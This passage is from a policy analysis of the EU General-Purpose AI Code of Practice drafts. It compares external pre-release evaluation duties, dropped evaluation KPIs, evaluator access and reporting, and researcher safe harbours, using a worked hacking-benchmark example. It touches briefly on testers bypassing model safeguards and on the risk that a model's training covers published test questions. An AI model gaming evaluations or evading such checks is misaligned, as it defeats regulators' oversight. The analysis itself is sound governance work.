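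A figure of 75 per cent would also have been falsely precise, because it would have been the sum of 40 debatable judgements. The Chairs did not mention this problem, and they never explained why they had chosen 75 per cent rather than 60 or 90.

The argument about burden played a smaller part. The Chairs ended the six-monthly reruns so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work", and providers had complained about the paperwork for the second draft's regular Framework reviews. But the Chairs did not cite workload as a reason for removing the targets on validity, reproduction or elicitation. Complaints also continued after the targets were removed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, still described some of the draft's provisions as "overly complex, inflexible". Explaining 40 tests in writing probably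 takes a company longer than counting how many pass, so the continued complaints are not surprising.

### Whether the reporting duties became sharper

The third draft's Measure II.8.3 contained most of the new reporting duties. The next table sets them beside the targets they replaced.

| Second draft's target | Third draft's reporting duty |
|---|---|
| State of the art: 80% or 50% | Explain for every evaluation why it is state of the art (large providers only) |
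| High validity: 75% | Explain the internal and external validity of every evaluation (large providers only) |
| Reproduced: 50% | Explain the reproducibility of every evaluation (large providers only) |
| Fully portable: 25% | None |
| Uncertainty reported: 100% | Explain the methods' limitations and the results' uncertainty |
| Elicitation hours: 75% or 33% | Explain the elicitation work for every evaluation |
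| Reruns every six months: 100% or 50% | None; update the Model Report after a material change in the risks |

The Chairs' claim is mostly right for a large provider. If the provider ran 40 evaluations, the old targets would have let it rely on 10 without high validity and 16 that were not state of the art. The third draft required a written case for all 40, so the AI Office would have learned more about each one. The provider also had to justify any lower level of rigour, explain the consequences for the test, and describe its testers' qualifications, access and resources.

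In the second draft, matching scientific peer review was only a goal. The third draft required all evaluation results reported to the AI Office to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or by a journal in the top quarter of its field. Small and medium-sized firms that could not meet this standard could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. The new standard was stricter, but would not have been much easier to apply than "high validity", because peer reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

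Other duties became weaker. For a provider with 12 highest-tier tests, the old target would have required somebody to repeat six of them. Under the March 2025 draft, the provider could instead explain how an outside team might repeat the tests, even if no team had done so. The Chairs dropped portability because they considered it covered by reproducibility and the rules on sharing tools, although those rules did not require any particular proportion of tests to be portable.

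Ending the six-monthly reruns clearly reduced providers' duties. A provider now had to update its Model Report only when it had reason to believe that the risks had changed enough to undermine its case for release. The Chairs listed events that could count, such as serious incidents or major improvements in evaluation methods, but the provider would usually be the first to judge whether one had occurred. A fixed schedule of tests might also catch gradual changes in a model when no single event would prompt the provider to look.

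The Chairs also softened one of the 100 per cent targets. KPI 5.2.1 had required providers to compare every identified risk with and without safeguards. The third draft required this only "as appropriate", because respondents had pointed out that a company cannot always sensibly remove a safeguard, such as one built into the model's early training. The 75 per cent target had also applied to small and medium-sized firms, but they no longer had to explain the validity of each test.

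### The case for keeping them

*EU GPAI Code* (2025), an article by the legal publisher LexisNexis, says KPIs were "designed to evidence compliance" with the Code's commitments, which is the main argument for them. If a provider admitted that 15 of its 40 evaluations had poor external validity, the AI Office could have pointed out that it had missed the 75 per cent target. Under the third draft, the AI Office would have had to argue that particular tests fell short of the required rigour and that the provider had no good reason for this. A company with more staff and more knowledge of its own model would often have the advantage in such an argument.

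Civil society groups criticised the third draft more broadly. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, argued that the Chairs had put "reduced implementation" ahead of stronger commitments. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that took part in the drafting, warned in its comments to the AI Office that the requirements were moving away from the spirit of the Act. Both objections concerned the draft's overall direction, so they only indirectly support keeping numerical targets.

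In another article, LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to expectations focused on results. That description fits the security rules, where the Chairs replaced lists of specific measures with a goal that companies could reach in their own way. It fits the evaluation rules less well, because the Chairs replaced numerical targets with more detailed duties to explain methods.

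The Chairs could have kept some KPIs and dropped the rest. In the copyright part, they moved some KPIs into the measures themselves, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. This was easier there because many copyright KPIs only required a company to keep or publish a document. A target of 100 per cent is equally easy to convert because it amounts to an ordinary duty, and the Chairs did convert the one on uncertainty. They could also have kept a duty to have some of the most important tests reproduced. It is much easier to check whether another team has repeated a test than whether the test has high validity, and the Chairs' objection about gaming would have been weaker if they had named the tests or risks concerned.

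### Numbers in the final text

The final text contains no KPIs and sets no percentage of evaluations that must be valid, reproduced or state of the art. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) replaces the 80 and 50 per cent targets with a general principle. Signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with a less advanced method. A provider whose model fails a simple but sound test of hacking ability may therefore not need to run an elaborate one, even if the simple test would have lowered its score on the old KPI.

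The numbers that remain are mostly minimum amounts and time limits, such as five random samples from each relevant evaluation and a six-monthly update for the most capable models. The Chairs added the 20 business days for testing in the third draft, which also removed the KPIs. These figures are easier to check than most of the KPIs were, but they do not measure the quality of a test. A provider could meet them with an evaluation from which the AI Office learns very little.

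Some of the duties meant to replace the KPIs were also dropped. Measure 7.3 of the final text omits the explicit duty to report uncertainty and the duty to explain each test's validity and reproducibility.

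## When external evaluators had to test a model before release

A provider could have met most of the KPIs with tests run by its own staff, but all four texts also covered external testing before a model's release. The November 2024 draft made this duty broad and vague, and the December draft applied it only under certain conditions. The March 2025 draft made external testing the default, and the final text keeps that default with two exceptions.

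To compare the versions, suppose the provider from the hacking example plans to put its new model on the EU market in December 2025. The new model solves 18 of the 40 exercises without its safeguards. The provider's previous model, on the market since early 2025, solves 12, and a competitor's model, also on the market, solves 19. The provider employs experienced security testers but nobody cleared to see classified information about biological weapons. The new model scores the same as the previous one on tests of knowledge that would help someone make such weapons.

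### The first draft

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The testers could be, for example, the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators", and providers had to follow any AI Office guidance on such testing. The testing was meant to assess risks and safeguards more accurately and to give people outside the company some assurance. It could also include a review of parts of the evidence that the provider had collected.

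The Sub-Measure had no exceptions, but it implemented Measure 17, under which providers had to enable independent assessment only "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". The Chairs also did not define "sufficient", so a provider that gave a consultant access for two days and one that paid several teams to test for months could both have claimed to comply.

The Chairs deliberately left much of this open. They asked when external assessment before deployment was appropriate, when it would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and whether outside experts should get involved before or during training. They also asked what made a third-party evaluator appropriate, how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", and whether the AI Office could help smaller providers arrange tests.

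The draft named the AI Office only as a possible external tester, so a provider could presumably have relied on private evaluators alone. The Decoder, an AI news site, slightly overstated the office's role when it reported that the AI Office and third parties were to carry out the tests.

The provider in the example would have found it hard to argue that outside hacking tests were inappropriate, since its model was so close to its own limit of 50 per cent. It had a better argument against outside tests on biological weapons, because the new model was no more knowledgeable than the old one. If the AI Office had disagreed, little in the text would have settled the matter.

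### Measure 16.1 of the second draft

Measure 16.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required qualified external assessors to carry out the relevant parts of the risk assessment before the model reached the market, but only for each systemic risk that met at least one of two conditions.

The duty applied if the provider could not show with sufficient evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market. Similarity to a model on the market would count as evidence, but new abilities or different safeguards might make this impossible to show. The duty also applied if the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk properly, for instance because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

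Even then, a provider could do without external assessors if it had tried in good faith to find qualified ones and failed. It had to start its search early and give early notice to any assessor it found, but the Chairs set no minimum length for the search. If the search failed, the provider would rely on its own assessment and justify the lack of an external one in its Model Report. The report also had to explain whether the conditions applied, so the AI Office could have checked the provider's reasons for not using outsiders. The Chairs proposed six KPIs for assessment after release but none for the pre-release duty.

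On hacking, the provider in the example could probably have avoided external assessment, because it had its own security experts and a competitor's model already on the market solved one more exercise than the new model. The new model's solving 50 per cent more exercises than its predecessor would not have mattered. On biological weapons, the provider would have needed external assessors because it lacked classified information, even though the new model had not improved.

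A weakness of the comparison with models already on the market was that Measure 16.1 did not require anyone to have found the other model safe, or any outsider to have tested it. The first company with a model of a certain hacking ability would have needed external assessors, but later companies could have avoided this by comparing their models with that one. This is reasonable if criminals can already use the first model and would gain little from a similar one. But if the first company had failed to find an assessor, no outsider would have tested any of these models.

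### The Chairs' reasons

The Chairs said some respondents to the first draft wanted stricter rules on external assessment, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular objected to a strict mandate. They said the market for evaluators was still young, external assessments might be unnecessary and onerous, and the measure could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime".

The good-faith exception dealt with the shortage of evaluators. The Chairs also widened the pool by not requiring evaluators to be resident in the EU and by allowing government bodies in different countries to recognise one another's results. A British or American government institute that met the criteria could therefore have tested a model for the EU market.

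The AI Act does not require a provider to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model. The fear of pre-approval arises because a slow tester can delay the release, and a critical report can make it awkward to go ahead, if outsiders must test the model first. If the tester is the regulator, the provider may feel that it needs the regulator's consent.

Together, some rules in the first draft gave providers grounds for this fear, though none gave the AI Office a veto. The Chairs named the AI Office as a possible tester and required providers to send it their reports before making release decisions. Under Sub-Measure 14.3, providers also had to state in their Frameworks when a decision would need input or authorisation from outsiders such as the AI Office.

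In response, the Chairs stressed that the results of external assessments would go into the Model Report, which was now due only when the model was released. They also said a provider could reject an assessor's conclusions as long as it stated its disagreement in the report. This answered the worry about a veto but did not help with delays, because the provider still had to wait for the assessors to finish.

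The Chairs also said their conditions followed their interpretation of Recital 114 of the EU AI Act. Under this recital, providers should evaluate their models before first placing them on the market, including by adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

A provider can read this as a free choice between its own staff and outsiders. The Chairs apparently read "as appropriate" to mean that external testing is appropriate in some cases, which the Code could then identify. The provider's reading is probably more natural, although "as appropriate" would add little if providers could always choose internal testing. Neither reading is conclusive, because a recital is not binding and Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate, does not mention external testing.

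Because the Code is voluntary, the Chairs could ask for more than the legal minimum, but companies might then see less reason to sign. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, criticized the third draft, arguing that demands beyond the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage to non-signatories.

### The third draft

In March 2025 the Chairs reversed the default. Commitment II.11 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required signatories to obtain independent external risk assessments, including model evaluations, before placing a model on the market, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Measure II.11.1 defined when a model met that condition.

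The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, welcomed the change. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said that it would be harder for providers "to self-exclude from independent external assessment". The wording supports her. Under the December draft, a provider did not have to use external evaluators if it had skilled staff and a comparable rival model was on the market. The March draft required them unless the provider could show that its model was sufficiently safe, and did not mention staff skill as a reason for an exemption.

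How much harder it became depended on what "sufficiently safe" meant. The draft introduced the terms "safe-originator model" and "safely derived model", and Project DISCO cited them when it complained of a lack of clarity. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face praised Measure II.4.2 for sparing providers duplicate work on derived models. The terms suggest that a provider could rely on an earlier assessment if it had built the new model from one already judged safe. That would be a narrower exemption than one based on similarity to a competitor's product.

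By contrast, the headline of LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) said that the draft "narrows third-party evaluations" and mentioned a grace period until November 2025. The grace period would have narrowed the duty in practice by letting providers release models for some months without external assessment. But Marcus could still be right about models released after that date.

She was also comparing the third draft with the second. She said the safeguards as a whole had become much weaker since the first draft, but it is less clear whether external assessment followed that trend. The first draft did not exempt safe models, but its phrase "as appropriate" might have let a provider exempt itself for almost any reason.

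Under the third draft, the provider in the example would probably have needed outside assessors for hacking risks. Its new model was clearly more capable than its predecessor, so the provider could not easily have argued that the model was sufficiently safe based on an earlier assessment. The competitor's score would probably not have helped much. The exemption also applied to the model as a whole, at least as the commitment was worded, so the provider might have needed outside assessors for biological weapons risks too.

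### Attempts to make the duty voluntary

The new default met resistance at once. Slaughter and May noted that technology industry bodies still considered the external risk assessments "burdensome". On 20 March, nine days after the draft came out, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, described mandatory assessment before release as "fiercely contested" and wrote of "mounting opposition from industry representatives". Both support mandatory assessment. Soder works for Interface, the think tank that published the statement, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit.

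*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German lobby register that apparently dates from April 2025, recommended that the Code encourage external assessment but not require it. It cited Recital 114, the small number of expert assessors and the lack of agreed criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. It argued that a mandate would use up limited risk-management resources without clearly helping regulators.

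The paper also suggested that the Code encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. In the second draft, either additional risk or missing expertise had been enough to create a duty. Under the industry proposal, a company with the expertise to assess its own model would not even have been encouraged to bring in outsiders, however dangerous the model was.

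In a separate passage about testing whole AI systems, the paper asked the Chairs to remove Measure II.11.1. The measure number may be a mistake, since the argument there doesn't concern external assessors and the paper elsewhere recommended keeping the measure as an option.

Soder and Oueslati instead proposed external assessment for every model unless the provider could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. They accepted that there were few evaluators but thought a mandate would give new organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. As a precedent, they cited the Digital Services Act, which requires outside scrutiny of very large online platforms every year even though the market for such scrutiny was also young.

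Their argument about supply is plausible, since few people will start an evaluation company if potential customers can decline to use one. But enough good evaluators might still not appear in time. Demand would be limited, however. Marcus cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the systemic-risk rules covered only about 25 models at the time, and the drafters expected the rules to apply to five to 15 companies at any given point. The harder problem may be the range of expertise that testing each model requires, from hacking to biological weapons.

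These documents show that industry groups asked in the spring of 2025 for the duty to become voluntary. They do not report that the Chairs agreed or planned to drop it, and it is unclear whether the Chairs considered doing so in private. The duty was still in the text published on 10 July. Six days later, Gil Gasiola (2025) still called it "a controversial provision" in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog.

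### The duty in the final text

In its final version, Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The duty applies separately to each systemic risk and covers the full risk assessment before release, but not the lighter tests during development.

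The duty also applies when a signatory has to repeat the full assessment, for instance because the model's risks have changed materially. The signatory can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which may include the external tests.

In one respect, the final text requires less than the December and March drafts. Those drafts covered external risk assessments, which included more than model evaluations. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators only for the model evaluations. In the example, they would run hacking tests and try to get past the safeguards, but nobody outside the company would have to check its estimate of how much damage criminals could do with the model.

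A signatory does not need external evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if it fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite a proper search. These exemptions correspond closely to two of the conditions in the industry paper. The paper's remaining condition, that the provider lacks expertise, does not appear, so a company with an excellent internal team must still look for outside evaluators. The paper probably had little influence on this outcome, because the second draft had already made allowances for low additional risk and failed searches.

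### Similarly safe models

The exception for similarly safe models replaced the second draft's comparison with models already on the market, but its conditions are much stricter. The signatory first needs a safe reference model. Either this model was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

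The signatory must know the reference model well, including its architecture, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Few companies have this information about a competitor's model, so the provider in the example could no longer rely on the competitor's 19 solved exercises.

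The signatory then compares its new model with the reference model for one systemic risk at a time. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards or the tools they can use, that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

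If the 40 hacking exercises count as such a benchmark, the provider's previous model could serve as the reference because it reached the market before July 2025. The new model solves 18 exercises (45 per cent), while the previous one solves 12 (30 per cent). With so few exercises, some of the gap may be luck, but the provider has to leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. It would therefore still need external evaluators for hacking.

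The two models have the same score on biological weapons, so the provider might not need external testers for that risk. The AI Office could object that a model with better practical skills can make the same knowledge more dangerous. If the provider answers that objection convincingly and has a qualified evaluation team, it can do without external testers even though it lacks classified information. The final text would therefore probably require external tests for hacking but not for biological weapons, whereas the second draft would have done the reverse. The final text's outcome seems more sensible for hacking, where the model has improved, but perhaps not for biological weapons, where the provider knows less.

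The exception's weakness is that a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an external evaluation, or any assessment under the Code. This weakness matters less as models improve, because a new leading model will usually score well above one from early 2025. Smaller or specialised models could still benefit from the exception.

The other weakness is that small improvements can apparently add up without triggering an external test. The signatory may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. A model that avoided external testing in this way can apparently become a reference model, if the signatory has completed the rest of the assessment and sent the AI Office the Model Report. If each new model solved one more exercise than the last, and the signatory called each increase minor, six new models would raise the score from 12 exercises to 18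 without any external test, although a direct comparison between the first and last models would have required one. The AI Office could object, but it would have to compare several Model Reports to notice the pattern.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A model could therefore stay on the market for half a year without an external evaluation or a valid reason for lacking one.

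### When a provider cannot find an evaluator

The exception for failed searches goes back to the good-faith rule of December 2024, but the final text describes the search in more detail. Samwald and colleagues require early search efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. Twenty business days equal the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed in March, though the Chairs may not have taken the figure from them. Because the public call is only an example, a signatory could try to show that a different kind of search was good enough.

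The guideline of at least 20 business days for testing also applies to external evaluators. A provider that holds a public call before testing would need to start at least 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the release. For a December release, the provider in the example would have to open its call by early October, or earlier to leave time for contracts and security checks.

A signatory that finds no external evaluator must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second draft's exception required only a justification. In the example, the model is just below the limit and no outsider has checked the testers' rushed elicitation, so the provider might have to treat the model as if it had reached the stricter tier and add that tier's safeguards. That possibility would give the provider a reason to search properly for an evaluator.

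The provider could still influence the result through the terms it offers. Qualified evaluators may decline if it pays little, insists on severe confidentiality rules or wants the tests done during a holiday. The final text does not specify what terms a signatory must offer in its call, but it does require signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, so a call that offered much less would hardly count as a proper search.

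Small and medium-sized companies get no separate exemption from external testing. They and small mid-caps may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources but has no duty to do so. This partly answers the question about smaller providers that the Chairs asked in the first draft.

### Who counts as qualified

The Chairs set out criteria in the second draft for who could act as an external assessor, after all sides had asked for more detail. Later versions kept most of these criteria in some form.

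| Criterion | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Significant expertise | Significant expertise |
| Technical skill | Skill and experience in model evaluations, if relevant | Skill and experience in model evaluations |
| Information security | Protocols sufficient for the level and type of access | Appropriate protocols |
| Confidentiality | Not listed | Agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs it |
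| Independence | Sufficient independence, with safeguards such as conflict-of-interest policies | Part of the definition of an external evaluator, not of the list |
| Recognition by the AI Office | Accepted in place of the criteria | Not listed |

The second draft allowed the AI Office and other government bodies to act as assessors, and it referred to a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office. Appendix 3.5 mentions neither government assessors nor such a list. A government institute can presumably still qualify if it meets the criteria, but the signatory now has to judge for itself whether an evaluator meets them.

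The final text also gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. These presumably apply to external evaluators too. The industry paper had criticised such lists in the third draft because they favoured one type of assessor and nobody had yet agreed on standards for the job. The final list is only indicative, and "equivalent research or engineering experience" can replace a doctorate, so a skilled hacker without a degree could still qualify.

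Outside evaluators need independence as well as expertise for their tests to be reliable. Soder and Oueslati compared purely internal testing to companies setting and marking their own exams, and cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as examples of the harm conflicts of interest can do. But Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years, and EY approved Wirecard's, so these two cases are better evidence for strict rules on independence than for external checks as such. A signatory chooses its own evaluators and will usually pay them, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

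Soder and Oueslati proposed that the AI Office run an accreditation scheme to check evaluators' competence and independence, but Appendix 3.5 contains no such scheme. The appendix does protect the tests by barring signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a company could learn the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

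### Use of the exceptions since 2025

It is unclear whether any signatory has used either exception since the Code took effect. A signatory that uses one must justify it in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office in confidence. The public may learn even less about similarly safe models, because signatories need not publish summaries of the reports on them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

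Some signatories may also have released models without external tests and without relying on an exception. According to Gil Gasiola, the Commission informally recognised a one-year grace period in which the AI Office would not treat signatories that fell short as having broken the Code, but would assume good faith and work with them towards full compliance. The AI Office may now be finding out what signatories did, since its August 2026 requests for information included questions about independent external evaluations.

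## External evaluators' reports, access and legal protection

An external test helps the AI Office only if the office learns what the tester found, and the access the company allows limits how good the test can be. In all four texts, the Chairs addressed reporting, access and the protection of outside researchers who study a model after its release.

Suppose the provider in the hacking example hires a consultancy to test its model before the December 2025 release. The consultancy builds better tools than the provider's own testers did, and the model without safeguards now solves 22 of the 40 exercises, or 55 per cent instead of 45, which puts it in the stricter tier. The provider considers the consultancy's tools unrealistic and releases the model with the safeguards it had already planned.

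### Reporting what the testers found

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* expressly required providers to hand over only the results of an outside review for more severe risks, not a tester's own report. The AI Office would probably have learned of the 55 per cent figure, but only as the provider described it.

Measure 5.4 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* went further by requiring the Model Report to include any reports from external assessors who had reviewed the model before deployment, subject to a responsible disclosure policy (agreed rules on who learns of a weakness, and when). Measures 5.2 and 16.1 also required the provider to describe whether and how these assessments had informed its decision, justify its choice of assessor, and specify any disagreement with the assessor's recommendations or conclusions. If it had used no assessor, it had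 to explain why.

The AI Office would therefore have received the consultancy's report alongside the provider's statement that the tools were unrealistic. It would have known at once to investigate whether criminals could build similar tools.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the duty to pass on testers' reports, but Measure II.8.4 limited it to "available" reports and to what existing confidentiality obligations allowed. Testers were to keep control over publishing their findings. The Chairs explained that a provider could refer to a report instead of reproducing it, and should respect existing agreements, such as restrictions on publication.

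Control over publication mostly protects the testers. Providers may publish their Model Reports, and a consultancy that sells hacking tests doesn't want its exercises on the internet, where future models could be trained on them. The confidentiality limit is more troubling. A company can normally waive secrecy that exists for its own benefit, so the limit should matter mainly when the secrets belong to the tester or to a government, such as classified information on biological weapons. But the Chairs did not make that distinction, so a provider could try to rely on a confidentiality clause it had drafted itself. It could also ask the consultancy to present its findings in a meeting, so that no written report was available.

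The third draft dropped the duty to state disagreements, and the Chairs did not explain why. A provider still had to describe whether and how external assessors had informed its decision. In the example, the provider could have written that the consultancy's work had helped it set a safety margin, without mentioning that the consultancy's score put the model in the higher tier.

In Measure 7.4 of the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept the limits on confidentiality and publication and added that a signatory does not implicitly endorse the reports it includes. The December 2024 rule required a provider that disagreed with its testers to write down its disagreement, but a provider can now attach their report without comment. The AI Office would then have to infer the dispute from the safeguards that the provider chose.

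The provider would find it difficult to leave out the score, because Measure 7.3 covers it even if the consultancy's report is confidential. But the AI Office might not receive the consultancy's own explanation of how it reached the score and why criminals could do the same. It might also have to wait for the external reports and the results, because a signatory that sends an interim report first can leave both out of it.

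The duty to justify the choice of assessor became slightly stricter. The second and third drafts exempted signatories that used an assessor recognised by the AI Office. The final text has no such exemption, so signatories must always justify their choice.

### Access, information and time

Under Sub-Measure 10.3 of the first draft, internal and external evaluators would get "enough time, model access, and compute budget" to evaluate a model properly, but the Chairs did not specify how much was enough. The sub-measure would also protect the provider's intellectual property and confidential business information where appropriate.

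The second draft added engineering support and, for external testers, information about the model. It also asked providers to work towards giving more evaluators grey-box and white-box access. An ordinary customer sees only a model's answers. A tester with grey-box access also sees some of its inner workings, and one with white-box access can inspect all of them, including the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour. Such access makes it easier to find abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal, but every additional person who has it could leak the model. Providers were to weigh the benefits against that risk.

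Stakeholders complained that this was still too vague, and in the third draft the Chairs wrote a much longer list. Its main items would have helped the consultancy in several ways:

| What testers were to receive, as necessary | Use in the hacking test |
|---|---|
| The model without its safeguards | Measures what the model can do if criminals get past the filter |
| The ability to train the model further, and tools such as scripts or a browser | Shows what a determined attacker could make of it |
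| High limits on the number of requests | Allows all 200 runs to finish in time |
| The model's written reasoning | May reveal that the model recognises a published exercise |
| Training data and past test results (best efforts only) | Shows whether the six published solutions were in the training data |
| Computing power and engineering support | Helps to find software faults like the one that stopped 20 runs |

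The Chairs also explained that the time allowed for testing had to be proportionate to the size of the risk, the novelty of the test method and the stability of the model. Stability matters because a company may still be training its model while outsiders test it. If the consultancy tests an October version and the provider improves the model's tool use in November, the score of 55 per cent may be too low for the released model. The guideline of 20 business days would not solve this problem if the testers used them on an early version.

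The third draft was more cautious than the second about deep access. Providers were to decide case by case and give the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous tests, rather than work towards grey- and white-box access for more evaluators. The Chairs wanted to make clear that companies should increase access only where strictly necessary. This protects the model's weights, but it leaves the provider to make the first judgement about what its testers need, and testers without internal access may struggle to prove that it would help.

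The Chairs also told providers they could refuse to work with evaluators who did not agree to protect trade secrets, even if this left them without any qualified evaluator. Companies had asked for this, and the request is understandable, since an evaluator may learn how a competitor's product works. But the Chairs did not specify that an evaluator who agreed could still discuss a dangerous finding with the regulator.

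The final text still requires signatories to give external evaluators adequate support. Signatories must also report what they provided, so the AI Office could discount a reassuring result from testers who never had access to the model without its safeguards.

### Freedom to report before release

Measure 16.1 of the second draft also gave external testers the ability to report their results independently and a guarantee against retaliation. The guarantee covered restrictions on access to the model, so a provider could not cut off a tester for an unwelcome result. It mattered most to testers who depend on being invited back, because a consultancy that loses access cannot study the provider's next model.

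Neither protection appears in the third draft's Measure II.11.1 or in Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which contain the rules on testing before release. The definition of independence covers part of the gap, because an external tester counts as independent only if the provider does not control its conclusions and recommendations. The provider therefore may not tell the consultancy to change 55 per cent to 45. But the final text does not expressly give the consultancy the right to share its conclusions with anyone other than its client.

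The third draft and the final text give external evaluators one way to report directly to the AI Office, by letting them send it details of their access and resources. Because this is an alternative to having the provider report those details, it was probably meant to protect the evaluators' confidential information. An evaluator could use it to tell the office that it had too little time, but the provision does not cover evaluation scores.

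The whistleblower rules offer limited help. Commitment 18 of the second draft restated the main duties in the EU's whistleblowing directive, including protection from dismissal, demotion and harassment. In the third draft, the Chairs moved most of this into possible background text because stakeholders feared that a summary might differ from the directive. They kept a shorter promise not to retaliate against "any worker" who informed the authorities about systemic risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the protections as "seemingly stripped back". However, the new promise also applied to companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the second draft had only encouraged to protect whistleblowers.

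An outside tester may not count as a worker of the provider, but the directive also covers self-employed people and contractors' staff. It applies whether or not the Code repeats it, so the consultancy's employees may have some protection. But the directive protects people who report breaches of the law, and a model solving 55 per cent of a set of hacking exercises is not in itself a breach, although the provider might break the law by hiding that result from the AI Office. The consultancy's safest course would be to insist, before signing, on a clause that lets it speak to the AI Office.

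### Testing after release in the first two drafts

A company knows who tests its model before release, but once the model is on the market, anyone with an account can study it. These researchers are often in a weak legal position, because the company's terms of use may forbid customers to bypass the safeguards, and researchers have to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. The company could close a researcher's account or threaten to sue.

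Sub-Measure 17.2 of the first draft required providers to enable "meaningful independent testing" after deployment, as appropriate. This could include giving independent researchers sufficient access, resources and assurances that the company would not retaliate against legitimate research. In the second draft, the Chairs noted that few respondents had objected to the measure, and they therefore focused on clarifying its loose wording. Testing before release had met much more opposition.

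Measure 16.2 of the second draft required sufficient exploratory assessment by external assessors after a model's release. Providers of closed models had to set up a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish researchers who followed agreed rules. They also had to offer secure and "non-restrictive" access to their released models, and they could not restrict the publication of findings that followed a responsible disclosure framework. If researchers submitted reports on risks, test methods and possible remedies, the provider had to include those reports in its Model Report. A provider could instead give access by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence.

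Six potential KPIs accompanied the measure:

- published rules for secure access, disclosure and reporting;
- a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws, with money or computing time as rewards and a guarantee against retaliation;
- access for independent assessors within 30 days of a formal request, except in exceptional circumstances;
- a policy allowing assessors to publish after a 60-day notice period;
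- all independent test results in the Model Report;
- a safe harbour policy protecting assessors who act in good faith from legal or financial consequences.

Unlike the percentages discussed earlier, these targets could have been checked without judging the quality of any test. For example, the AI Office would only have had to establish whether a provider gave a researcher access within 30 days. Providers could still have gamed the targets, for instance by claiming exceptional circumstances for every awkward application, but this would have been easier to notice. Measure 16.2 only encouraged incentives such as bug bounties, while KPI 16.2.2 treated a bounty programme as something the provider should have established.

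### Research access in the third draft and final text

The Chairs removed these six targets along with all the others in March 2025, but moved some of their contents into the measure itself. The new rules were more generous to researchers in some respects and less generous in others.

| Subject | Second draft (including KPIs) | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions open to researchers | Released models | Released models and versions without certain safeguards | Most capable released versions, their written reasoning if available, and versions with the fewest safeguards |
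| Cost | Not specified | Free credits for non-commercial research | Free |
| Longest wait for access | 30 days | Not specified | Not specified |
| Publication | After 60 days' notice | After at most 30 days | After at most 30 business days |
| Researchers' results in the Model Report | All of them | New reports in an updated Model Report, consolidated where appropriate | No express duty |
| Bug bounties | A target | One possible method of monitoring | One possible method of monitoring |

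Measure II.11.2 of the third draft required a research programme with access through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. Stakeholders had objected to the phrase "non-restrictive access", and the Chairs clarified that an API was enough and that companies could apply stricter criteria to more sensitive versions. Researchers would also have gained access to models without their safeguards, whereas the second draft's post-release measure had covered only models as deployed. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what criminals could do if they stole it or got past the filter.

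The final text places research access in Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate free access and publish the criteria for selecting them. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps can ask the AI Office for help. Free access no longer depends on the research being non-commercial, so the consultancy could apply too. A provider can also meet the duty by offering the model's parameters for download. Under the third draft, the only alternative to the research programme was full open-sourcing, defined to include the training data and code.

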